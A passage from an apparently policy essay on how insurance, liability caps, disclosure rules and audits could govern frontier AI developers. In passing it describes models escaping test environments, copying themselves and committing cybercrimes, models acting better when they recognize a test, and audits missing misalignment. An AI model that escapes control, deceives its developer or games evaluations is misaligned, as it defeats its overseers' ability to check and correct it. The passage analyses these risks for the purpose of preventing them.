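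That may be too generous, because Michigan started with more leaks, so its rate had further to fall. If its rate had fallen by the same percentage as Illinois's, it would have ended at about 3.5 leaks per 100 sites. By that comparison, private insurance prevented about 2,000 leaks, which is still a large effect. Gas stations closed at almost the same rate in both states, so closures don't explain the difference. Owners might have hidden leaks to keep their premiums low, but the researchers think this unlikely because the fine for not reporting a leak was $11,000 a day, and state regulators required a check for leaks whenever an owner removed a tank.

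Everyone in this study had insurance. It compares cover priced by risk with cover at a flat price, so it shows that pricing by risk can undo moral hazard, but not that insured companies are safer than uninsured ones. Boomhower's study of Texas drillers, who had to post bonds that many bought from insurers, is better evidence for that claim.

*Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* (Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther, 2011) makes a theoretical case that insurance can work where fines and safety rules don't. Small firms escape fines by going bankrupt, and they ignore rules because agencies can't afford to monitor them all. The bankruptcy argument applies to AI, but the monitoring argument mostly doesn't, because a regulator could visit every frontier developer in a week, whereas Michigan had about 26,000 tank sites.

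### When insurance reduces harm and when it only spreads the cost

Besides adjusting premiums, insurers can reduce accidents by making customers pay the first part of any loss, or by refusing to cover companies that lack basic security. American car insurers jointly fund an institute that crash-tests cars, and insurers lobbied for compulsory airbags. In a study that Trout cites, drivers who let their insurer monitor them became 30% safer.

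But an insurer can also save money by helping its customers avoid liability, without making anyone safer. According to research by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, insurers that cover cyberattacks have hired lawyers who hide damaging information about what went wrong. The same practice would be harmful in AI, because the public depends on developers to investigate their own failures.

The first factor in Trout's framework for predicting which of these will happen is how badly companies behave without insurance, because insurers can only correct mistakes that companies are already making. The second is whether insurers have the means and the motive to correct them. The table applies the framework to frontier AI.

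| Insurance is more likely to reduce harm if... | Why | Does this hold for frontier AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Companies take too little care without it | There is more for insurers to correct | Yes for catastrophes that hurt third parties, but much less for small product faults |
| There are a few large customers | Inspecting each one is worth the expense | Yes |
| The insurer could lose a great deal at once | It can't wait for claims to teach it about the risk | Only if the law requires large policies |
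| Liability is clear and strict | Lawyers can't do much to reduce the bill | Not under current American law |
| The insurer specializes in the industry, and ideally its customers own it | It knows the technology, and customers gain from preventing losses | Not without government pressure |
| The insurer has few competitors | It keeps the benefit of its own safety research | Probably, if the law covers only the largest risks |
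| The danger is familiar and changes slowly | Past losses are a guide to future ones | No |

Trout concludes that insurance could do a lot of good in frontier AI, but only if the law is designed carefully. A law that made many AI companies buy about $100 million of cover for all sorts of accidents would achieve very little. Insurers would compete on price, exclude catastrophes and wait for claims. The largest developers would use *captives*, subsidiaries that insure only their parent company and are unlikely to tell it when it is being reckless. Alphabet and Microsoft already have captives.

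The better law would apply only to the few developers at the frontier and only to specified catastrophes. Each developer would need at least about $2 billion of cover from a financially strong insurer that was not its own subsidiary. The policy couldn't contain usual exclusions such as biological weapons or the failure of a power grid. Trout would encourage developers to form a *mutual*, an insurer owned by its customers, which could borrow their engineers and pay for shared safety research. If they refused, the government would make insurance companies provide the cover jointly, at a higher price.

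Trout's examples of accidents where insurance could help include a model that escapes during testing, copies itself to other servers and commits several major cybercrimes. The intrusions of 2026 were milder, but they also happened during testing, and one testing firm's setup error affected several developers. An insurer covering all of those developers would have had a strong reason to inspect the testing firm, while each developer had less reason because it stood to lose only its own share.

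A mutual insurer's owners would be the companies it was supposed to discipline, and they might all prefer low premiums and easy inspections. To prevent this, Trout would require the mutual to hold a high financial rating, which it would lose if it charged too little. This would work only if the rating agencies understood AI risk better than the mutual did.

### What insurers sell now

Insurers wrote most business policies without AI in mind. A policy for professional errors might still pay if an AI agent gives a customer bad advice, and a general liability policy might pay if a robot hurts somebody. Trout reports that in 2025 insurance brokers expected existing policies to cover most of the losses AI had caused so far, such as losses from invented facts and copyright violations.

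Insurers have noticed that they may be covering AI without charging for it. Courts tend to interpret ambiguous policies in the customer's favor, so insurers have started to explicitly exclude AI. In late 2025 Verisk, which drafts standard wording for the industry, was preparing exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies.

Other insurers sell the missing cover separately. Startups such as Armilla AI, Testudo and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which employs Trout, offer specialist policies, as do older insurers such as Munich Re and Chubb. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, January 2026) described major insurers piloting policies for losses caused by chatbots that make things up. This part of the market seems to be developing without compulsion. Customers want to know that a product works, and an insurer's willingness to insure it gives them some evidence.

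Existing insurance does not help much with catastrophes. The specialist policies that Trout surveyed covered only small and medium accidents involving a company's customers. Ordinary policies almost always exclude warlike acts, radiation and the failure of critical infrastructure, and they cap the payout on each claim.

Insurers told Trout that a few of them might sell a developer up to a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover. The annual price would be 6–10% of the maximum payout, or $18–30 million for a $300 million policy. Typical cyber insurance costs 0.05–0.5%. Ignoring expenses and profit, premiums of 6–10% would cover a full payout every 10 to 17 years. That suggests the insurers either think a disaster is quite likely or, more plausibly, have little idea how likely it is and are charging extra for the uncertainty. Trout expects that nobody would sell cover much above $500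 million without government intervention.

So if a law required $2 billion of cover, developers would have to buy something that insurers don't sell. That could amount to a ban on frontier AI, which Trout doesn't want. Governments have faced this problem before, with nuclear power.

### The Price-Anderson Act

In the early days of nuclear power, American utilities were reluctant to build plants without affordable insurance, and insurers wouldn't provide it. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required plant operators to buy insurance and, in return, limited what they could owe after an accident. It also directed claims to the operator, so victims wouldn't have to work out which supplier was at fault. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) describes nuclear energy as the most direct parallel to frontier AI among the industries it examines.

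The money comes in two layers. The first is private insurance from American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies with a monopoly on this cover. The second, which dates from 1975, requires every nuclear operator in the country to contribute to the remaining costs if an accident costs more than the first layer can pay. The Act caps liability at the total of the two layers, which is the most insurance available to the industry.

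The operator owes nothing above the cap. The federal government originally promised to cover some of the excess, but phased out that promise as the industry took on more of the risk. If an accident's damages exceeded the cap, victims would have to bear the remaining loss or hope that Congress paid for it.

In the private layer, American Nuclear Insurers offers little more cover than insurers did in 1957, after adjusting for inflation, according to Trout. European countries that belong to the Paris Convention on nuclear liability bring in public money more explicitly. According to Tran, the operator there is responsible for the first €700 million, the country with the plant pays the next €500 million, and the member countries jointly pay the last €300 million. The total of €1.5 billion would cover less than 1% of a $1 trillion AI catastrophe.

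The second layer of American nuclear insurance resembles Friedman's proposal to make frontier developers pay for one another's catastrophes, so it is a useful test of whether rivals would start to police each other. Trout points out that nuclear operators set up no effective body to police themselves until after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and suggests that this was partly because the second layer costs them nothing until something goes wrong. However, the layer was only four years old at the time of the accident, which is a short trial.

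After Three Mile Island, nuclear plant operators created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and reports on them. They also formed a mutual insurer, which sells policies only to members of the institute and now uses the institute's inspections in setting premiums. When one utility ignored warnings, the institute took them to the utility's board and the federal regulator, and the utility's chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

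Nuclear power therefore offers some support for private policing combined with government regulation, but not for private policing alone. The operator of Three Mile Island already had liability insurance from the specialist pool when its reactor melted down. The institute has worked alongside a federal regulator that can take away an operator's license. Trout doesn't claim that insurance could fully replace regulation.

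### Whether to cap what developers owe

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, recommended a system close to the Price-Anderson model for AI. Frontier developers would be strictly and exclusively liable for accidents that caused a catastrophe or easily could have. The law would cap the damages and require developers to carry insurance.

Trout argues that a cap on liability need not favor the industry, because bankruptcy already caps what a company can lose. If the law set the cap well above what a company could pay by itself and required it to buy insurance up to that level, the company would bear more of the cost of its risks than it does now. Without a cap, premiums would be unaffordable. Trout also doubts that a cap much above $200 billion would make developers more careful, because they can do only so much to prevent a disaster. A higher cap would mainly reduce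 AI development.

Weil thinks Price-Anderson is the wrong model because the public bears any harm above its liability cap. That might be tolerable for nuclear power, where regulators know how to make a plant safe, but nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI systems safe. Weil therefore wants developers to bear the risk of the worst outcomes, either directly or through private insurers. In his view, a cap makes sense only if liability is meant to compensate victims rather than prevent catastrophes.

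Trout's argument works well for small developers. A startup worth $1 billion that has to insure itself up to a $20 billion cap faces a much larger expected cost than before. But the largest developers are worth far more than $20 billion, which is about the limit of commercial insurance. In the earlier example, a company worth $800 billion has a 0.1% chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe, so without a cap it expects to pay $800 million. A $20 billion cap would cut that to $20 million, and a $200 billion cap would cut it to $200 million. Either cap would weaken the company's incentive to be careful, unless Trout is right that the extra exposure makes no difference to how careful it is, which nobody has tested.

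Compulsory insurance doesn't need a cap on liability, though. A law could make developers insure the first $2 billion or $20 billion of harm and leave them liable for the rest with everything they own. Price-Anderson combined insurance with a cap because the government wanted companies to enter an industry they were avoiding. AI companies don't need that encouragement, so the case for a cap is weaker than it was for nuclear power, although insurers might still ask for one. Trout's later article also treats a cap as an optional way to lower premiums that might increase moral hazard.

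Weil also supports compulsory insurance, with requirements that rise as models gain dangerous capabilities. A developer that couldn't persuade an insurer to cover its model could deploy it only if investors put up enough capital instead. Trout would not let large companies insure themselves this way. Trout seems right if the aim is to correct overconfidence, because a rich company that wrongly believes its model is harmless will readily set aside capital it never expects to lose, and no outsider will have checked its reasoning.

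Private insurers can't cover a $1 trillion catastrophe under either plan. Trout has suggested the government could insure developers against such losses and charge them according to their risk, which would work much like a tax on dangerous models. But governments often price risk badly. The federal flood insurance program has struggled with it, and the state tank funds didn't try to set premiums by risk.

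### Pricing a risk without loss data

Insurers usually set premiums from past claims. When there are none, they have to work out how an accident might happen and estimate the chance of each step. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, who inspect and rate plants and can add a surcharge to the premium. Their ratings match the federal regulator's reports on the same plants reasonably well.

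Insurers may also have judged the overall danger of nuclear power better than the government did. A 1981 study worked backward from nuclear premiums and found that insurers seemed to expect one serious accident every 400 years of reactor operation. An official report from 1975 had estimated one every 20,000 years. In a country with 100 reactors, the insurers' figure implies an accident every four years, and the official figure implies one every 200 years. Trout cites a 1992 review of actual events that found the insurers' figure more accurate. The comparison is a little unfair, because insurers had seen the Three Mile Island accident by 1981, whereas the official report was written before it.

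Insurers have done much worse with dangers they hadn't thought about. Before September 11, 2001, American insurers typically covered terrorism in ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion, and afterward the price of each dollar of cover at Chicago's O'Hare Airport rose more than 275-fold. During the COVID-19 pandemic, life insurers coped fairly well because they had planned for epidemics, but business interruption insurers lost heavily because they hadn't foreseen long lockdowns. Trout concludes that insurers can price a danger once they have recognized it, even with poor data, and that governments and markets didn't foresee these events either.

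People have been warning about AI catastrophes for years, so insurers know the danger exists, but estimating it for a particular company is harder. Nobody can yet inspect a model the way an engineer can inspect a reactor's pumps and valves and work out what happens if they fail. Anthropic's pre-release audits failed to detect how misaligned some of its models were, and an insurer's engineers would probably have relied on similar tests.

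Schwarcz and Wolff expect that insurers will struggle to price the risk of individual AI companies and will rely on crude measures such as a company's size and industry. Trout accepts much of this but argues that crude premiums would still help. A developer that had to pay more for every large deployment might release fewer dangerous models, or release them more slowly.

That benefit is real, but it differs from the one in the startup example. If the $100 million premium depends only on the startup's size, taking the $30 million precaution won't lower it. The fuel tank study found fewer leaks when insurers charged less for better tanks, and there insurers could identify a better tank by its age and walls.

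An insurer that can't price precautions can still require them. For example, it might make a developer check that test systems are offline, or protect its agents against malicious instructions hidden in web pages. The insurer is then writing safety rules, and it has to know which rules work, just as a regulator would. Its interest in safety is also narrower than a regulator's. Under a $2 billion policy, the insurer loses the same amount whether an accident costs $2 billion or $1 trillion. It has good reason to prevent the accident, but no financial reason to pay for a precaution that would only stop a $2 billion accident from becoming a much larger one.

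## Mandatory standards, disclosure and outside audits

A legislature can also write safety rules itself. Unlike an insurer, it has reason to care about harm that exceeds a policy's limit. It still has to know which rules work, and how much it needs to know depends on what it requires of developers.

A *disclosure rule* requires a developer to publish or report information, such as its test results. A *process rule* requires it to take certain steps, such as running the tests. A *result rule* requires it to achieve an outcome, such as a model that almost never breaks into a real company's systems, and lets the developer choose the method.

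### What a regulator has to know

Officials who want to prevent a repeat of the 2026 intrusions could write a disclosure rule that gives developers three days to report any intrusion. They would only need to know what might go wrong and who should hear about it. They could instead require developers to check that test systems are offline, but then they would need to know that stray connections cause intrusions, which was much easier to see after the incidents than before.

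A result rule might allow one intrusion per million test runs. Officials now need a reason for choosing that number and a way to measure the rate. If a model fails with probability *p* on each run, the chance that it gets through *n* independent runs without failing is

(1 − *p*)^*n*.

If a model fails with probability *p* on each independent run, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* runs falls below 5% when *n* reaches about 3/*p*. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a million, a developer would need about three million runs without a failure. Developers can manage that many runs for some small failures, but the runs would have to resemble real use, and a model might behave better when it recognizes a test. Nobody can run this test for a catastrophe that would happen only once.

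Rules that specify a result work well for cars because officials can crash one into a wall and measure the force on a dummy. The test resembles a real accident, and a car can't detect the test and behave differently. Nobody can specify how to make a highly capable model safe, which is a reason to specify the result instead. But if officials can't measure that result, the developer decides whether it has complied.

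Some evidence from other industries suggests that the less demanding kinds of rule help. In the 1990s, several American states made factories study their use of toxic chemicals and write plans to reduce it, without telling them which changes to make. Bennear (2007), in *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?*, studied 14 such rules using data on about 31,000 plants and found that plants under the rules cut their toxic releases more than other plants did. This is encouraging for AI, since a state that knew little about each factory could still get results by making it study its own chemical use. However, a developer that studies its model may find a reason to delay a profitable release, rather than the savings that factories often find when they study their waste.

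The evidence for disclosure is weaker than its supporters once thought. In 1998 Los Angeles County began making restaurants display hygiene grades. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that hospital admissions for food poisoning then fell by about a fifth. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) traced the fall to the end of a salmonella outbreak in Southern California. Disclosure also had an advantage there that it lacks in AI, because a diner who sees a bad grade can eat somewhere else, while a website owner can't avoid a model that somebody else is using.

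Process rules can fail when companies treat them as paperwork. *Catastrophic Liability* cites research finding that, before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, Japanese nuclear operators and officials followed formal procedures while overlooking "uncomfortable knowledge". An AI developer could likewise run every required test without asking whether the tests would reveal the danger.

### California, New York and the European Union

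Lawmakers have mostly required disclosure and safety procedures. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model. New York's RAISE Act started out stricter, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that brought it closer to California's law. The EU AI Act goes further, requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 describes one way to meet these duties. Developers that refuse to sign it, as Meta did, must show in some other way that they comply.

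| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the heaviest duties | Developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have over $500 million in annual revenue | The same | Providers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 operations |
| What they must publish | Safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | Much the same | A summary of training data, plus summaries of the framework and model reports where needed to address risks |
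| What they must report privately | Critical safety incidents, and risks from internal use every three months | Safety incidents | Full framework, model reports and serious incidents |
| How fast they must report incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm |
| Who enforces the rules | State Attorney General | State Attorney General and a new office in the Department of Financial Services | European Commission, through its AI Office |
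| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Enforcement | Possible since January 2026 | Starts in January 2027 | Fines possible since August 2026 |

The figures for New York's fines come from Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. The firm's later alert, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, gives a cap of $1 million per violation and doesn't mention a higher cap for repeat offenders. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) reports that the new office can also write detailed rules. New York could therefore add requirements later without passing another law.

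The European law covers more models because its computing threshold is a tenth of California's. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using evidence such as benchmark results, the model's autonomy and its number of business users. It could therefore still cover a dangerous model that a new technique had made cheap to train. ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) includes the legislature's finding that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in the future and that the state may then need another law. California's heaviest duties also depend on a revenue test, so they would not apply to a laboratory with billions of dollars from investors but no product to sell.

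SB 53 goes beyond disclosure by letting the state fine a large developer that breaks its own framework (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*). The state therefore doesn't need to know how to make a model safe, because it requires the developer to write its own process rules and then enforces them.

#### Would developers have had to report the intrusions?

California's SB 53 probably doesn't cover Anthropic's four cases. Under the law, a loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, requiring actual harm for some kinds of incident was one of several late changes that narrowed the bill. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can also count, even if nobody gets hurt, but Anthropic found no attempt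 at concealment in the four cases. New York's law probably has the same gap. European rules are more likely to cover an intrusion, because signatories of the Code agree to report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days.

A reporting deadline also does little if developers don't look for incidents. California's 15 days run from discovery, according to the National Law Review, so the deadline would never begin for a developer that never searched its logs. Anthropic took until August to discover its January intrusion. The required summaries of risks from internal use may help a little, since a developer has to examine its internal use before it can summarize the risks. But the public won't see the summaries, because another late change to SB 53 made them confidential.

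### What a fine means to a developer

California's maximum fine is $1 million. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had revenue of about $400 billion in 2025, so it took in that amount about every 80 seconds. OpenAI reportedly had revenue of about $13 billion that year, or $1 million around every 40 minutes. Even for the smallest company with these duties, whose revenue is $500 million, the maximum fine is only 0.2% of annual revenue.

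Suppose a developer commits in its framework to a test that would delay a release by a week and cost $20 million in lost sales. Under SB 53, the developer would save $19 million by skipping the test, even if it were certain to be caught and pay the maximum fine of $1 million. The fine alone wouldn't change the decision, though fines for several violations could add up and bad publicity might cost more than the fine.

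Legislators originally wanted larger fines, though even those would have mattered little to a company as large as Alphabet. The same committee analysis records that California's maximum fell from $10 million to $1 million before the bill passed. New York's first version allowed $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*.

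The maximum European fine, by contrast, is 3 percent of revenue, or about $12 billion for Alphabet. That is enough to make most precautions worthwhile if the company expected the Commission to impose it. The Commission can also order a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the European market. It has had these powers over frontier models only since August 2, 2026, so there is very little enforcement to judge. Companies' expectations of enforcement will depend on the first few cases.

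### Whether the documents match what developers do

The first well-known dispute under SB 53 was about what OpenAI's framework required. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as a high cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project argued that the framework therefore required safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, and that OpenAI hadn't put them in place. OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only for models that could also work on their own for long periods, but conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

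Ambiguous wording favors the company that wrote it. A prosecutor would have to prove that OpenAI broke a promise when reasonable readers disagree about what it promised. SB 53 also gives developers a reason to promise less, since a vague or modest framework is harder to violate. Companies can change their promises, too. In May 2025, before SB 53 existed, Anthropic narrowed its security standard to exclude some kinds of attack by insiders, about a week before releasing Claude Opus 4. SB 53 now requires a large developer to publish and justify a material change to its framework within 30 days, but nobody has to approve the change.

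Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro is a simpler example. Google made the first version available in March 2025, calling it experimental, and published its model card, a short document on the model's abilities and risks, about three weeks later. A law can fix this kind of delay fairly easily. SB 53 requires a developer to publish its report by the day it deploys the model, and anybody can check whether it met that deadline.

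In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for public evidence that 16 companies had kept promises made to the Biden administration. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over half. On protecting model weights from theft, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. A zero doesn't prove that a company left its weights unprotected, because it could have good security and say nothing about it. But outsiders can't tell which is true, and that is the argument for making disclosure compulsory.

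An honest report can also be wrong. In September, Anthropic voluntarily corrected its July 2026 account of the database intrusion. The July version was detailed, but it would have misled a regulator that received nothing else.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), writing to the Senate with other advocacy groups such as Consumer Reports and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, argued that transparency would keep falling short without binding federal standards and compulsory independent audits. The case for audits is strong, since someone has to check what developers disclose. Writing binding standards also requires knowing what to put in them.

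### Following an audit through

An auditor can check whether the developer did what its framework promised, or assess whether the framework would keep people safe if the developer followed it perfectly. An accountant with a checklist could do much of the first job, but the second requires expert judgment about the danger.

On July 6, 2026, Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers. A developer must hire an outside auditor every year to check its compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The heaviest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in revenue (Greenberg Traurig, *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, fines are limited to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million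 for later ones, and the audits don't start until January 2028. Several generations of models will have been released and replaced by then.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the first version of the federal FRONTIER Act in July 2026, and Trahan has since revised it. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the July version, which sets requirements for frontier developers by size. A "large" developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development over three years, would have to publish a framework that meets minimum federal requirements and pay for an annual compliance audit. A "very large" one, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent, would also have to hire an *independent verification organization*, a private body licensed by the government to judge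 whether the developer's safeguards are good enough.

#### Choosing the evaluator and giving it access

Under the July bill, the developer would choose and pay a licensed verifier, which gives the verifier a reason to please the developer. A new official in the Commerce Department would decide who gets a license. Fathom, which supports the bill, favors competing verifiers that can improve their methods and can lose their licenses if their work turns out badly. But if developers want the easiest inspection rather than the most thorough one, competition could make the methods worse, and revoking licenses would have to be the main safeguard against lax verifiers.

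The verifier could see unredacted documents, records and assessments at any time. This would be a big improvement on published reports, from which developers can remove trade secrets and security details. The summary is less clear about whether a verifier could run its own tests on the model. This matters because Anthropic's own audits failed to detect serious misalignment in some of its models, and a verifier that only read those audits would have missed it too.

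The European Code calls for more testing by outsiders. Signatories agree to have qualified external evaluators test a model with systemic risk before release, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or they can't find a suitable evaluator. Evaluators need adequate access and time, and the Code recommends at least 20 working days for most tests. The second exception is understandable, since few organizations can do the work, but a developer in a hurry to release a model might not search thoroughly for an evaluator.

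An auditor also depends on people inside the company to tell it what the documents omit. SB 53 protects employees who report serious dangers, though legislators removed the protection for contractors. The July FRONTIER Act provided no way for whistleblowers to report violations, as Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* pointed out.

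#### What happens to a bad finding

If the verifier decides that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days and a final order up to 90. The Secretary needs new findings to renew a final order. The developer can demand a hearing, where the Secretary has to justify the order, and can then go to court. Disobeying an order costs up to $10 million per violation per day.

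Those consequences are serious, but the threshold is high. A catastrophic risk means at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, from one incident. The risk must also be present or impending. If a verifier finds that a model is too dangerous but that no catastrophe is impending, the July summary includes no similar duty to refer that finding to the Secretary. Prosecutors could fine a developer up to $1 million per violation per day for breaking the verification rules, or $365 million over a year, but they would first have to show that an unfavorable opinion amounts to a violation.

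#### Judging safety without a federal standard

Under the bill, a verifier judges whether the developer has reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. The July definition of "acceptable" requires a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill doesn't write technical safety standards into law, a choice that Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praised because the best practices will change.

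This is a result rule under which Congress would ask a private company to decide how safe a model must be, instead of deciding itself. The verifier would need to estimate the chance of a catastrophe, which Weil's juries and Trout's insurers also struggle to do, and a license wouldn't make that any easier.

The definition also allows risks that a court might call careless. In the earlier example, a model has a 0.1% chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe, and Learned Hand's test would require a $450 million precaution. If the model's expected benefits are $5 billion, they outweigh the $1 billion of expected harm, so the model passes the bill's test even without the precaution. Unlike Hand's test, the bill's test doesn't consider whether the developer could cheaply have made the model safer.

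#### Where the bill stands

The July version went to two House committees, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows no further action. Targeted News Service reported that Trahan published a summary of her revised version on November 19, with the full text to follow. The biggest change is in how the bill treats state laws. The July version would have overridden California's, New York's and Illinois's rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the new version leaves stronger state laws alone. The revised bill still has no binding federal safety standards and relies on independent verifiers, as before.

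It has also lost its Republican co-author, Obernolte, who isn't formally on the new bill, although Trahan says they are still talking. Bills expire when a Congress ends, so supporters will have to reintroduce it after the next one begins in January 2027. A rival proposal, the SAFE AI Act, would have the government set safety standards and test models itself. That approach depends more than Trahan's on officials being able to work out what a safe model looks like.

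### A general duty to take care

Senate negotiators have considered another way to avoid writing detailed standards. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) describes a draft that would require developers to show they are taking reasonable precautions, and under which the commerce secretary could ask them for proof.

This *duty of care* would borrow its central idea from negligence law, but officials could enforce it before anyone was hurt. If the duty had existed in December 2025, an official could have asked a developer what it was doing to stop its models from reaching the internet during tests, and could have objected to the answer before the first known intrusion in January. The developer would have had to explain why its precautions were reasonable, even though no rule mentioned internet connections.

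The same flexibility makes the duty hard to enforce. If the official and the developer disagree about what is reasonable, they need independent evidence about the model to settle it. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that senators were still arguing about who should run the safety tests. Amy Klobuchar, the senior Democrat in the talks, wanted developers to work with government experts. Without tests of its own, the Commerce Department would mostly be judging models by what their developers wrote about them.

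The draft would also let the government block the release of some models, and let developers challenge that decision in federal court. It might not cover incidents like the intrusions. Republican Senator Ted Cruz said his work with Klobuchar and the majority leader, John Thune, was about catastrophic biological and nuclear threats.

The Senate negotiators' draft still had no published text in mid-September. By the end of that month, efforts to pass binding safeguards had stalled, and Republican senators had blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. On December 4, Hashim and colleagues listed the three serious frontier AI bills in Congress and did not include the draft. Democrats take control of Congress in January, so any later version may be quite different.

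### When breaking a rule proves negligence

None of the state laws lets victims sue over a breach. California's Attorney General can fine a developer that violates its framework, but the person the model hurt gets none of the money. The breach could still help that person win an ordinary negligence claim.

In *Martin v. Herzog* (1920), a man was driving a buggy at night without the lights required by a New York statute when a car hit and killed him. Judge Cardozo held that leaving the lights off without an excuse was negligence in itself, which American courts call *negligence per se*. The jury doesn't have to work out what a reasonable person would have done, because the legislature has already decided. The party alleging negligence still has to prove that the breach caused the harm.

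Someone harmed by a frontier model could use this doctrine only if the broken rule was meant to prevent that kind of harm. In the English case *Gorris v. Scott* (1874), a shipowner failed to keep sheep in pens as the law required, and a storm washed the sheep overboard. Their owner lost his claim because Parliament had required pens only to stop disease from spreading.

SB 53 is aimed at catastrophes that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage. The owner of a hacked database would therefore have much the same trouble in court as the owner of the sheep in Gorris v Scott, whose loss was not the kind the law was meant to prevent. A victim of an AI-designed virus would have a much better argument, provided the developer's violation helped cause the harm. Skipping a promised test might do that, but publishing a report late usually wouldn't.

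New York courts can treat a breach of a statute as negligence in itself, but treat a breach of an agency's regulation only as evidence of negligence. If the new office in the Department of Financial Services writes the most important safety rules, proving that a developer broke them will help victims less in court than if the legislature had written them.

*Catastrophic Liability* argues that the voluntary risk management framework published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology already has some legal force, because American courts judge defendants by reasonable practice and not just common practice. A victim's lawyer could use the framework to show what a careful developer would have done, but a court could find it too general to settle whether a developer should have run a particular test.

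Rules that require testing also help with Ramakrishnan's worry that liability discourages developers from looking for danger. A developer that is legally required to test can't avoid liability by staying ignorant. And once every developer has to publish its results, a careful one no longer stands out for having documented evidence that could be used against it.

### Whether following the rules is a defense

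Complying with a safety rule usually isn't a complete defense to a negligence claim. American courts generally treat such rules as minimums, so a driver who stays under the speed limit in thick fog can still be negligent. Similarly, a jury might give weight to a developer's full compliance with SB 53 but could still decide that a reasonable company would have done more. The California legislature encouraged this view by writing into SB 53 that safety will partly depend on developers "taking due care".

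Europe's revised product liability directive also treats breach and compliance differently. A court presumes that a product was defective if it failed to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. But compliance protects the producer only if obeying the law caused the defect, which should be rare.

Negligence law in the United States is mostly state law, so a federal statute that overrides state AI rules could also block lawsuits, depending on its wording. The July FRONTIER Act would have overridden state AI laws but preserved generally applicable laws, which should include negligence. The Senate draft would also override state AI laws, but without a text it is unclear whether victims could still sue.

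Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990) explain why it's worth keeping both liability and safety regulation in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*. A company that can't be sure how much care a court will demand may spend too little on safety in the hope of a lenient court. Adding a safety rule can correct this, and the best rule is then less strict than it would need to be without liability.

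The table gives a simplified example of how this might work, in which a developer chooses how much to spend on precautions. All amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Spending on precautions | Expected harm | Total cost to society | Chance of losing in court, liability alone | Developer's expected cost, liability alone | Chance of losing, with a $10 million rule | Developer's expected cost, with the rule |
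|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 50% | 50 | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| 10 | 60 | 70 | 30% | 28 | 60% | 46 |
| 20 | 35 | 55 | 25% | 28.75 | 50% | 37.5 |
| 30 | 30 | 60 | 20% | 36 | 40% | 42 |

Society does best if the developer spends $20 million. With liability alone, the developer spends $10 million, because spending another $10 million would save it slightly less than $10 million. Without liability, a regulator would have to know that $20 million is the right amount and require it.

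Now suppose the regulator requires only $10 million. Before the rule, half of the courts the developer might face would have excused it for spending nothing. If the rule eliminates courts that lenient and leaves the others in the same proportions, the developer's chance of losing at each level of spending doubles. Spending only the minimum becomes too risky, so the developer spends $20 million, which is the right amount even though the regulator didn't know it.

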